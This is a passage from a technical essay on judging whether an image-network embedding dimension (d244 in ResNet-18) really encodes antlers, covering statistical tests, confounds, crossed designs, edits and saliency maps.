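Dragging images first also leaves the user with only a few sliders to try. But Lin's objection still partly applies, because the slider experiment gives a clear answer only if a person can recognise the dimension's meaning on the map. If d244 is polysemantic, a map of deer alone may show only one of its meanings, and the user will give the slider a label that is wrong for most other photographs.

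### Steering maps with words

More recent systems avoid the question of what a dimension means by letting users express concepts in words. In *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that individual dimensions of image data often have no specific meaning. The user types a question, such as whether a picture shows day or night, and Qwen, a model that can answer questions about images, labels every picture in words. CLIP, a network that turns both images and text into lists of 512 numbers, then embeds each picture and its label, and the system draws the map from the average of the two embeddings.

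On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reweighting the image features put night-time pictures of cars in one group and night-time pictures of boats in another, even though the collection has no labels for time of day. Without those labels, Oliveira and colleagues couldn't calculate how often the answers were right. They point out one ship, apparently photographed in the evening, that Qwen had probably mislabelled as "night".

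With such a system, a user could ask whether each deer has antlers and get a well-sorted map within a minute, at the two to four pictures per second that Oliveira's team measured. This is a much better way to sort deer than searching for the right slider. But the map would not be evidence about the image embedding, because the label alone could separate the deer even if no dimension of the original embedding had anything to do with antlers.

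Work at Virginia Tech, where DeepVA was developed, has moved in the same direction. In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) still have users group examples by hand, but a language model then describes what the members of each group have in common. The model selects other documents that fit each description and writes a short text for each document, which the system adds to the document's embedding. One of their objections to feature weights is that the weights leave the user's intention implicit. Users can't read and correct a list of 512 weights as they can a written description.

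The test used 112 research papers in four subject groups, with five examples from each. The original map had an adjusted silhouette score of 0.21. Using only the embeddings of the generated texts raised the score by 0.47. As a control, replacing each generated text with random text of the same length from the same document lowered the score by 0.23. The improvement therefore came from the content of the generated texts, not merely from changing the embeddings. DeepVA has no comparable control, such as raising randomly chosen dimensions in the same way as d244 and checking how often the deer seemed to line up by some nameable property.

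This method gets expensive because it calls the language model separately for every document. In their follow-up on larger collections, Liu and colleagues use a single call to describe all the groups, then shift each embedding towards the group it most resembles. For 5,000 medical articles, this cut the cost of one rearrangement from about $32 to 2.5 cents. The cheaper method raised the adjusted silhouette score more (by 0.30, compared with 0.26) but was worse at keeping articles on the same subject next to each other.

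Another experiment used CLIP embeddings of 2,583 photographs of people doing twelve actions. The score rose by 0.20, and the method assigned 70% of the photographs not used as examples to the right action. It separated waving from brushing teeth, which had been badly mixed up on the original map, but left some pictures of texting and pouring liquid in the same region.

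## When a separation between images counts as evidence

To judge how strong the map of d244 is as evidence, one needs to measure how far apart the two groups of deer are and to know how large that separation would be for a dimension unrelated to antlers. Both can be calculated without the map, from each deer's value of d244 and whether it has antlers.

### Putting a number on a separation

With 50 deer in each group, the AUC is the share of the 2,500 possible pairs in which the antlered deer has a higher value than the one without antlers, counting ties as half. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the dimension still separates the groups, with the antlered deer at the low end.

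The standardised mean difference is the average for the antlered deer minus the average for the others, divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. For a correlation, one gives each deer a 1 if it has antlers and a 0 if not, and measures how closely the values of d244 follow those numbers on a scale from −1 to 1. If both groups are the same size and their values form bell curves of equal width, the three measures carry the same information:

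| Standardised mean difference | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Real values are often less regular. If a channel responds in only two of 100 images, both with antlers, and the other 98 tie at zero, the AUC is 0.52, barely better than chance, however far apart the map places the images. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) labels each dimension with the concept that gives the highest AUC, but its formula gives no credit for ties, so this channel would score 0.04.

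None of this tests the claim that d244 orders the deer by antler size. A dimension can have an AUC of 1 and still rank the antlered deer in random order. Correlating d244 with antler size over all 100 deer is not a sufficient test either. Suppose someone rates the antlered deer from 1 to 5, with ten deer at each rating, and gives the others 0. A dimension that is on for antlers and off otherwise would have a correlation of 0.83 with these ratings, although it doesn't distinguish small antlers from large ones.

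It is better to calculate the correlation within the 50 antlered deer. If d244 has nothing to do with size, this correlation will exceed 0.28 in either direction only about 5% of the time. The result is also fairly independent of the search for d244 if that search used only the yes-or-no labels. But Bian and colleagues searched by looking at maps, so a pleasing order may have influenced their choice.

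### How often luck does the same

The six images dragged in the deer task were three deer and three others. If a dimension is unrelated to deer, all 20 ways of arranging the two kinds along it are equally likely. Two of the 20 separate the groups perfectly, with the deer either all above or all below the rest. About 51 of 512 unrelated dimensions would therefore separate these six images perfectly by chance, so a gain in weight after such a drag is very weak evidence that a dimension encodes deer.

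The 94 images that the user didn't drag are a better test, because a dimension that separates the six dragged images by luck is no more likely to separate the others. If a user tries three such dimensions, the best of them will average an AUC of only about 0.55 on the undragged images. The best of all 51 would average about 0.64.

But this check is only partial, because Bian and colleagues used the undragged images to decide when to stop. They dragged sets of different sizes until the remaining images also moved to the right positions, and each further attempt made it more likely that this would happen by chance.

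Now suppose that someone skips the dragging and computes the AUC of every dimension on all 100 deer. For a dimension unrelated to antlers, the standard deviation of the AUC is

√( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 50 in each, this is 0.058. The highest of 512 random draws from a bell curve lies on average about three standard deviations above the middle, so the best of 512 independent, useless dimensions would have an AUC of about 0.68. Considered alone, 0.68 looks like a highly significant result.

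The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the chance for each of the 512 dimensions must be below about 0.01%. If separations in either direction count, the AUC must then be at least 3.9 standard deviations from 0.5, which means above about 0.73 or below about 0.27. Bykov and colleagues also give each label a p-value, the probability of a separation at least that large arising by chance. Their method picks the best concept from a long list, so the p-value needs a similar correction for the length of the list.

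Luck is nevertheless a poor explanation for d244 if the published pictures are as clear as Bian and colleagues suggest. Suppose the nine deer with the highest values all have antlers and the nine with the lowest have none. A random order would produce this about four times in a million. The chance that at least one of 512 dimensions would do so, in either direction, is at most about 0.4%. The association between d244 and antlers in those 100 photographs is therefore probably real, whether it is strong or weak.

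### Correlated dimensions and untrained networks

These figures treat the 512 dimensions as independent, but many are correlated, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score by luck. If they behaved like 100 independent dimensions, the best useless one would reach about 0.65 instead of 0.68, and a bar of 0.73 would be stricter than necessary. The average of 51 lucky dimensions per drag would stay the same, but the number would vary more between drags because correlated dimensions tend to succeed or fail together.

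Shuffling the labels corrects for testing 512 dimensions at once. Each shuffle assigns the 50 "antler" labels at random among the 100 deer, and one computes all 512 AUCs and records the one farthest from 0.5. After a thousand shuffles, the threshold for the real labels is the distance from 0.5 that only 5% of the recorded AUCs exceed. Shuffling leaves the embeddings unchanged and so keeps the correlations between dimensions, which means one doesn't have to guess how many dimensions are independent.

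*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends shuffled labels among other controls, and notes that 20 shuffles are enough to get a p-value just below 0.05. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number.

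The paper reproduces the mistake with a language model with random weights. Many of the model's internal components correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, and again, correcting for the number of tests removes the effect. A harder problem is an effect that clearly exceeds chance but is no larger in the trained network than in an untrained one.

This could well happen with Bian and colleagues' "ground" concept, which they linked to d184. A ResNet-18 with random weights still gives different outputs for green and blue pictures, so some of its dimensions would probably separate grass from sky. Even the colour histogram separated them. For antlers, an untrained network is a more demanding comparison than shuffled labels, because its dimensions can pick up differences in colour and brightness between the two groups of deer.

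### When antlers are rare

Half of the deer in the antler task had antlers. The share is far smaller in most collections of photographs, which changes what a high value of d244 implies.

Suppose 80% of images with antlers and 10% of images without them score above a threshold on d244. In a set of 50 images with antlers and 50 without, 40 with antlers and 5 without score above it, so 89% of the images above the threshold show antlers. In a set of 10,000 images of which 1% show antlers, 80 with antlers and 990 without score above the same threshold, so about 7% of the images above it show antlers.

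If the values for each kind of image form bell curves of equal width, the AUC is 0.93 in both cases, but the correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.21. The AUC stays the same because it compares one image of each kind, regardless of how common each kind is. The claim that "large values of d244 imply the presence of antlers" could therefore be true of the 100 deer and badly wrong for photographs in general.

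If antlers appear in 1% of images, then for 89% of the images above the threshold to show antlers, only about one in a thousand images without antlers can be above it. Fifty deer without antlers are too few to test this. Even if none of them were above the threshold, the true rate among such deer could still be as high as 6%, and the rate among other photographs would be unknown.

### Measures that can tell a right label from a wrong one

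A useful measure should give a lower score to a label that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checks whether 18 measures do this. It begins with an imaginary unit that responds only to pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat.

One common measure is the share of high-value images that show the concept. It gives perfect scores to both "pet" and "animal". The reverse measure is the share of images with the concept that have high values, and it gives perfect scores to "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that have both the concept and a high value by the number that have at least one. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, while "dog" gets 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

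The two tests apply the same idea to real networks. The missing-labels test starts with the best label for a unit and removes it from a random half of the images that carry it, imitating a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many carry it, imitating a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal units.

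The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language models.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 score and IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference between group averages | 60% | 99% | Fail |
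| Share of high-value images that show the concept | 99% | 0% | Fail |

The names in the paper can mislead. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's value, whereas in the antler test the value is a prediction of the label. The AUC in the table appears in their results as "inverse AUC", and the measure in the last row, which most people would call precision, appears as "recall". (What they call plain "AUC" fails too, on the extra-labels test.)

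The same reversal affects AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over all thresholds. The version that passes uses labels to predict high values. The more familiar version uses d244 as the detector. It passes on real networks but fails in simulation when exactly half of the images have the concept, as in the antler task.

Among the measures that pass, correlation is probably the best choice for d244. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure identifies the right label for units whose meaning is known, and correlation did best overall. Cosine similarity, which came second, is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so adding 1 to every value of a unit can ruin its score without changing anything important. This is a drawback for ResNet-18, whose dimensions are never negative and so have averages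 above zero. F1 combines the two shares from the pet example into one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, but both require choosing a threshold.

Looking at the images with the highest values amounts to using the measure in the last row of the table. All nine top images for d244 show deer, so by this measure "deer" is at least as good a label as "antler". The nine lowest images also show deer, which rules out "deer" as the explanation for the separation.

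### Why AUC fails and what it is still good for

AUC fails the missing-labels test when concepts are rare. Suppose that d244 responds equally to antlers and bicycle wheels, and to nothing else. Of 10,000 photographs, 100 show antlers and another 100 show wheels. An image with antlers scores higher than the 9,800 that show neither and ties with the 100 that show wheels, so the AUC for "antler" is 0.995, even though only half the images with high values show antlers. The wheels hardly affect the AUC because they appear in only 1% of the images without antlers. The problem is much clearer from the correlation, which is 0.70, and the IoU, which is 0.5.

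The difference between group averages fails for the same reason, even when divided by the standard deviation, because 100 wheel images barely change the average of 9,900 images.

Narrow labels also tend to score higher in practice. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 labelled photographs to apply their method to the averages in ResNet-18, the kind of dimension d244 appears to be. For dimension 88, the label "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck" has an AUC of 0.96 but covers only 0.3% of the photographs. When they required a broader label, they got roughly "public transport or motor vehicle, but not car", which covers 1.6% and has an AUC of 0.82. The narrow label has the higher AUC even though it leaves out other vehicles that the dimension plainly responds to.

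AUC remains a good way to compare many dimensions on one fixed concept. If the labels for "antler" stay the same, a bias towards narrow labels can't favour one dimension over another. AUC also has a known chance level, doesn't depend on units, and can show that a dimension is useless as a detector. In the set of 50 antler images and 50 others, it even falls, as it should, when labels are missing. Removing half of the antler labels lowers a perfect detector's AUC from 1 to 0.83.

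A correlation over a wide range of images would be better evidence of detection, but it requires labeling many images. If 1% of images show antlers, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten that do. Choosing mostly images with high values would reduce the labeling, but correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues drew half of each sample from the top 0.2%.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) corrects for the uneven sampling by using importance sampling, which picks informative images more often but gives each of them less weight in the final score. This cut the cost about 30-fold compared with random sampling. A better way of combining several raters' answers reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

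### How many images a guarantee takes

A separation measured on a sample will differ somewhat from the separation in the whole population of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large the difference can be. For AUC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

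where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that show the concept. If someone picks the best of several candidates, δ must be divided by the number of candidates. Yan and colleagues have many concepts for one dimension in mind, but the same reasoning covers many dimensions for one concept.

For 100 deer, half of them with antlers, 512 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the formula allows an error of 0.45, so only an AUC above 0.95 would guarantee that the dimension is better than chance. The bar of 0.73 is much lower because it is based only on how high useless dimensions score by luck. The formula is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution of values.

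More images are needed when the concept is rarer or when more dimensions are tested. Reducing the error to 0.05 for all 512 dimensions takes about 7,900 images if half of them show antlers, and about 200,000 if 1% do. For a single dimension chosen in advance, the numbers are about 3,000 and 75,000. These figures assume that the images are a random sample from the population of interest, so they don't apply to a hand-picked set of 50 images with antlers and 50 without.

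In their simulations, plain accuracy, the share of images on which label and thresholded value agree, settled down fastest. It is still a poor measure because it fails both sanity tests. For a rare concept, most images have neither the label nor a high value, and these images dominate the score.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the original images 100 times, with repeats allowed, and find the unit's best label each time. They then keep the most frequent labels until these cover at least 95 of the runs. On ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, the most frequent label was the best one in 67% or 79% of runs on average, depending on the labelling method. A single run can therefore easily give a unit a label that another sample of images would not.

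One could do the same with the 100 deer by finding the dimension with the highest AUC in each resampled set and counting how often it is d244. If d244 had the highest AUC 95 times, the choice would at least be stable. If it did so only 20 times and a dozen other dimensions accounted for the rest, there would be little reason to single it out.

The paper also gives a formula for the probability that the right label is among those kept. The formula assumes that the right label is one of the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they aren't, because every run reuses the same photographs. If most of the antlered deer in the original set stand among trees, the same will be true in nearly every resampled set, and a dimension for trees could win every time.

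### Choosing on one set and testing on another

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. Dragging images of deer and trying sliders is exploratory, so a user can do it freely. Concluding that large values of d244 imply antlers is no longer exploratory and needs its own test.

The simplest remedy for the luck of the search is the step missing from the antler test, a set of held-out images. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that the images used to evaluate a label should not overlap with those used to find it. With the 100 deer, one could proceed as follows:

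1. Split them at random into two halves, each with 25 antlered deer and 25 others. Photographs of the same animal go into the same half.
2. Drag images, move sliders and compare maps on the first half only, for as long as necessary.
3. Write down one dimension, the direction in which antlers should lie and, if the claim involves a threshold, the threshold.
4. Compute the AUC and the correlation on the second half, once.

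Of 512 dimensions unrelated to the concept, the one that best separates the first half of the images would reach an AUC of about 0.75 there, but only about 0.5 on the second half. Because only that dimension is tested on the second half, an AUC of 0.66 is enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The full search requires 0.73, even though it uses twice as many images.

If the user looks at the result on the second half of the images and then picks another dimension, that half has become part of the search and can't be used to test the new choice. Testing it would need a third set of images.

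Splitting the 100 deer images protects only against a chance result, because both halves share the collection's backgrounds and its artificial balance of antlered and antlerless deer. To support the claim that d244 detects antlers, the test images should come from a large and varied collection in which antlers are as rare as usual. Ten thousand photographs with antlers in 1% of them would include about 100 positive cases, enough to measure the AUC well, and 9,900 photographs without antlers in which to look for other things that make d244 high.

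## Which concept the separation follows

If d244 separates deer with antlers from deer without them, and would do so again in new photographs of the same kind, chance is not a good explanation for the separation. But d244 could still be tracking something that usually accompanies antlers in such photographs, rather than the antlers themselves.

In a well-known example of this problem, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

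They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. When they saw the same pictures again with the influential areas highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without highlighting, so the second look may explain some of the change. Still, more than half of these trained students had not mentioned the snow or the background before the highlighting, even though they had seen both mistakes.

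Held-out data from the same collection doesn't expose this kind of fault. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out posts but only 57% of web pages on the two subjects, because it relied on features such as authors' names.

Bian and colleagues had this example in mind when they compared deer with birds. Branches resemble antlers, so they could also explain the separation in the antler task. Choosing groups with similar backgrounds is sensible, but it works only if trees are about equally common in both groups, and Bian and colleagues don't report tree counts.

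### What else goes along with antlers

The table lists some rivals to "antlers". They are possibilities to test, not findings about d244.

| Property | Why it might go along with antlers | Photographs that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | Stags may be standing in woodland more often | Stags in open grass, females among bare trees |
| Raised head | Antlers are easier to see when the head is up | Grazing stags, alert females |
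| Sex and body size | In most species only males grow antlers, and males are larger | Stags that have shed their antlers, female reindeer with antlers |
| Season | Most stags have full antlers in autumn and lose them in winter or spring | Stags and females in the same autumn woods |
| Close-up framing | Photographers may zoom in on impressive antlers | Distant stags, close-ups of females |
| Contrast against sky | Antlers stick up above the head, where there is often sky | Antlers against dark leaves, females' ears against sky |

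The cheapest check is to count. If a share p₁ of the antlered deer and a share p₀ of the others have branches in the picture, a dimension that only detects whether branches are present separates the two groups of deer with an AUC of

0.5 + (p₁ − p₀) / 2

If branches appear in 60% of the antlered pictures and 56% of the others, their presence alone gives an AUC of 0.52, too low to explain a clear separation. With 80% and 20%, the AUC is 0.80. An AUC of 0.95 would require a difference of 90 percentage points, which anyone who counted the pictures with branches would notice. However, a dimension that responds to the amount of branches could separate the pictures better than the formula suggests, and several rival concepts could together produce a clearer separation than any one of them. A low AUC for one rival therefore doesn't establish that the separation follows antlers.

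Sex is harder to separate from antlers than branches are. The association is biological, not an accident of who took the pictures, so adding more photographs of ordinary deer won't remove it. A dimension that encoded "adult male deer" would sort nearly every autumn photograph the same way as one that encoded "antlers". The difference matters for the claim that d244 encodes antlers, even if it doesn't matter for sorting autumn photographs.

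### Close-ups raise the average

Framing deserves particular attention because of how the network computes the embedding. If d244 is the average of a channel's 49 responses, and the channel responds with strength r in m of the 49 positions and not at all elsewhere, then

d244 = r × m / 49

If a channel responds to deer fur with strength 2, a distant deer that covers 5 positions gets a value of 0.20, and a close-up that covers 40 gets 1.63. The second value is eight times as high, although the fur is the same. If photographers tend to move closer to deer with antlers, this channel will separate deer with antlers from deer without them, even though it doesn't respond to antlers.

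Area also affects a channel that does respond to antlers, because antlers cover about four times as much of the image when the deer appears twice as tall.

One way to check is to replace the average with the largest of the 49 responses. In the fur example, the largest response is 2 for both the distant deer and the close-up, so the separation disappears. A channel for antlers should still separate the groups, although it may respond less to antlers that are very small in the picture. Another option is to crop every photograph so that the deer fills the same share of the frame, but the images are only 96 pixels wide, so the enlarged ones would be blurrier, which would add a new confound.

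### A collection with nothing but deer

A map of only deer can't show whether d244 is also high for chandeliers, coral or bare trees. It also can't distinguish "antlers" from broader concepts such as "something on top of an animal's head", because the collection has no goats, cattle or rabbits.

A limited range of candidate labels causes a similar problem. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as possible labels for a dimension. A language model then suggests new labels, an image generator draws five pictures of each, and the method picks the label whose pictures have the highest average value on that dimension. One dimension seemed at first to stand for pool tables, but it responded more strongly to weightlifting, which was not among the starting labels.

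For d244, the most informative images to add would be near misses, such as goats with horns, antlers mounted on a wall, leafless trees and hat stands. It is enough to run them through the network and compare their d244 values with those of the antlered deer, without placing them on a map.

### Who names the pattern

DeepVA's designers knew which concept they were looking for, so they were likely to notice antlers and could have missed that the same deer had their heads up. Blind naming avoids this by showing pictures sorted by d244 to someone who has never heard of the antler hypothesis and asking them to write down what changes from one end to the other. The same person also sees pictures sorted by several other dimensions, and a few "placebo" sets in random order. If people confidently name patterns in the placebos, a confident name for d244 is weak evidence of a real pattern.

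Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used 70 dimensions to summarise how similar the representations of different objects are in VGG-16, another convolutional network, and asked 12 people to name each dimension. For each one, people saw a grid of 30 pictures and could give up to five labels. The top row held the pictures with the highest values, and the rows below went further down the ranking, to the 32nd percentile. This is better than showing only the extremes, as DeepVA does with its rows of the nine highest and nine lowest deer, because a good name should also fit pictures with middling values.

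People need the option to answer that they see no pattern. In Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, online raters sorted 1,059 dimensions from 162 vision models into "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred in other models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. A rater agreed with the majority about two thirds of the time on these four broad categories, and agreement on an exact name could easily be lower.

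A second group of people could then test the name. They would read only the name, such as "deer with antlers", look at pairs of new pictures, and guess which picture in each pair has the higher value of d244. Guessing right in 90% of pairs would show that the name is useful, since random guessing would be right in 50%.

Blind naming removes the observer's expectations but not the confounds in the pictures. Someone who has never heard of the hypothesis may still write "antlers" when the dimension follows branches, because people notice a deer's antlers. In the 2025 study, dimensions derived from people's similarity judgements mostly concerned what an object is, whereas those from VGG-16 more often concerned how it looks, or a mixture of the two. So people may tend to name an object when the network is responding to a shape or texture.

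### Crossing antlers with branches

A crossed design removes the correlation between two properties by including every combination of them in equal numbers. For antlers and branches, this means 25 photographs with both, 25 with only antlers, 25 with only branches, and 25 with neither. The average values of d244 below are invented.

| | Branches | No branches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
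| No antlers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | |

The main effect of antlers is the difference between the row averages, 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The main effect of branches is the difference between the column averages, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. In this example d244 varies with both, and antlers have twice the effect of branches.

An unbalanced collection would give a misleading result. If 80% of the antlered deer and 20% of the others stood among branches, the same four values would produce averages of 0.86 and 0.34, so antlers would seem to add 0.52 instead of 0.40. The error would be larger for a dimension that responds only to branches. If its value were 0.8 with branches and 0.2 without, the two groups of deer would differ by 0.36 in the unbalanced collection and by zero in the crossed one.

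The four cells also need a look of their own, because main effects can hide an important pattern:

| | Branches | No branches |
|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No antlers | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Antlers make a difference of 0.60 to d244 when there are no branches and no difference when there are. A dimension that detects thin branching shapes, whether on a deer or a tree, would produce this pattern. The main effects alone, both 0.30, could also come from a dimension that responds a little to each property. The pattern is called an interaction, and it takes more data to detect than a main effect. With 25 photographs per cell, the uncertainty in the difference between the two antler effects is twice the uncertainty in the main effect.

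The shark and snake pictures in Lin and colleagues' simulation already have this form, with ten open-mouthed and ten close-mouthed animals of each species. A dimension that only distinguishes sharks from snakes can't separate open mouths from closed ones in this set, which is partly why it was a hard test for reweighting. One could also use the set to calculate the two main effects for each of the 512 dimensions.

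Crossing controls only the properties someone thought to cross. The open-mouthed sharks might all be close-ups, for instance. Crossing antlers with all six rivals in the earlier table would take 2⁷ = 128 kinds of photograph, and some, such as antlered females of most species, hardly exist.

### Changing one thing in the same picture

Editing avoids much of this difficulty. An image-editing model removes the antlers from a photograph of a stag, and both versions are run through the network. The branches, season, framing and body size are the same in both, so they can't explain a change in d244.

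Comparing each picture with its own edited version is also more precise than comparing different deer. Suppose d244 has a standard deviation of 0.3 across deer, and the effect of the edit has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 edited pairs, the standard error of the average effect is 0.02. With 20 antlered deer and 20 different deer without antlers, it is 0.09.

Zaigrajew and colleagues check their labels this way, removing the labelled object with an image-to-image model and measuring how far the dimension's value falls. A fall alone is not quite enough evidence, because the edit may leave a smudge or an unnatural patch of sky that affects the network. A good control is to remove something else of the same size, such as a branch, and see whether d244 falls as much. Adding antlers to a female is also a useful test, because it should raise d244 if the dimension encodes antlers.

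Editing models can also change features the user didn't select. The system in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off while keeping the rest of the picture, but it does so "respecting feature correlations". This makes the pictures realistic but could be a drawback here. If the model has learned that deer without antlers are smaller and have thinner necks, it might also change the deer's size and neck when it removes the antlers, which would reintroduce the confound. Someone should therefore compare the two versions before trusting the result.

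Research on the brain suggests how much such controls can matter. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, looked for brain regions that respond to each of 260 visual concepts. The usual method picks the regions that respond most strongly to pictures of the concept, much as one might pick d244 for its high values on antlered deer. They added two kinds of comparison picture:

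- Edited pictures, in which the concept is gone but the rest is as similar as possible.
- Pictures of related things that often appear with the concept. For human hands, these might be legs, whole bodies or robot hands.

Over 70% of the regions found by the usual method failed to respond specifically to the concept. The test was strict because it compared each original with the edited version that produced the strongest response, and some of those responses would be high by chance. Most of the responses were also predicted by a model of the brain, not measured. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions of ResNet-18 would fail. The same test would work on those dimensions, and it would be much cheaper because measuring d244 doesn't require a brain scanner.

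### Where in the picture the dimension responds

A saliency map is a version of the picture in which brighter areas had more influence on the network. Han and colleagues adapted an existing technique so that the saliency map takes account of the weights in the projection:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids of responses after each ReLU.
2. Multiply each of the 512 channels in the last layer by the weight of its dimension.
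3. Average the 512 weighted channels into one grid. Average the channels of each earlier layer too, without weights.
4. Enlarge the last grid to the size of the one before it, and multiply the two position by position.
5. Repeat this, layer by layer, until the result is the size of the image.

If all the weight is on d244, only channel 244 survives the second step, and the saliency map shows roughly where that channel responds.

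Han and colleagues compared saliency maps from before and after the user dragged images. In the trial with horses and people, the people became brighter. In the trial with open and closed mouths, the snakes' mouths became brighter and the sharks' bodies dimmer. The maps also suggested that two edamame pods with three seeds had ended up near those with two because a disease spot had dominated or because the pod lacked the obvious outline of three seeds. The projection alone would not have revealed this confound.

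For d244, bright trees and dark antlers would be strong evidence against the antler label. Bright antlers would rule out a background explanation in that picture, but they would not show which property of the antlers matters, such as their branching shape, thinness, position at the top of the animal or contrast with the sky. Highlighting worked well for the wolves because the snow and the animal were in different places, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same place. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the important pixels such methods highlight are hard to connect to meaningful concepts.

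The sharp detail in these maps may not come from d244. The last grid has only 7 by 7 positions, so at the usual input size each one corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, which could easily contain both an antler and the branch behind it. Because the filters overlap so much, the response at each position can also depend on pixels from anywhere in the image, although nearby pixels usually matter most. The finer detail comes from the earlier layers, which the method averages without regard to d244, so an antler against a bright sky might stand out whichever dimension has the weight. Making the same map for a few unrelated dimensions would show whether the bright antlers are specific to d244.

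### Three checks that a label can pass and still be wrong

Mahner's team used several of these methods together in the 2025 study. Their 70 dimensions were values chosen to reproduce 20 million judgements, based on VGG-16's embeddings, about which of three images was the odd one out. None was simply one of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding, but a weighted sum of those numbers explained at least 75% of the variance in each dimension, so each was close to a direction. The weighted sums let the team calculate the dimensions for new and altered images. The team checked the dimensions' names in three ways.

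First, they made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which finds influential areas of an image using gradients (how much the result would change if a response changed slightly). The bright areas contained what the labels suggested. Han and colleagues had also tried a version of Grad-CAM but found it poor at picking out specific features of an object.

Second, they used an image generator to produce pictures with very high values on a chosen dimension. They started from the highest-scoring of 100,000 random pictures and adjusted them to raise the value further. The resulting pictures again seemed to match the labels.

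Third, Mahner and colleagues changed one property of a picture at a time. They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved, and replaced the background around a manhole. The dimensions mostly rose or fell as we would expect from their names. These are only a few examples, but they are the most direct of the three kinds of evidence because the rest of the picture stayed the same.

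The labels looked less convincing when the researchers compared the network's dimensions with similar ones derived from 4.7 million human judgements. The network's "animal" dimension was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some pictures of animals. A dimension for string-like things also included other objects.

The three checks missed this because they mostly tested whether the named property was present and had an effect, not what else could raise the dimension. The label "antlers" could pass all three even if d244 were just as high for a bare tree. The heat maps could highlight the antlers, the generated pictures could show stags, and removing the antlers could lower d244.

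## Whether the concept lies on a single dimension

Suppose that d244 passes every check for confounds and really does follow antlers. Other dimensions could still follow them too. To say that the concept lies on d244, one has to assume three things:

1. The axes are privileged. Something in the network's computation sets the 512 dimensions apart from all other directions.
2. The concept falls on one axis. No combination of dimensions tracks antlers clearly better than d244 does.
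3. That axis carries nothing else. A high value of d244 means antlers, and not antlers or bicycle wheels.

None of these guarantees the others, and moving one slider on a map of deer tests very little of any of them.

### Stretching without rotating

The weighted distance adds up the dimensions' squared differences separately, so weights can't isolate a slanted direction. If two images differ by a on one dimension and by b on another, their squared difference along a direction with coefficients u₁ and u₂ is

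(u₁a + u₂b)² = u₁²a² + u₂²b² + 2u₁u₂ab

The squared distance between two images along the direction d10 − d391 is a² + b² − 2ab, where a and b are the differences between the images on d10 and d391. Weights can produce the first two terms but not the last, because they stretch or shrink the cloud of images along its 512 axes without rotating it. For example, if one image is 3 higher than another on both d10 and d391, the two have the same value of d10 − d391 and should be in the same place on a map of that direction. But with both weights at 1 and the others at 0, the distance between them is 4.2.

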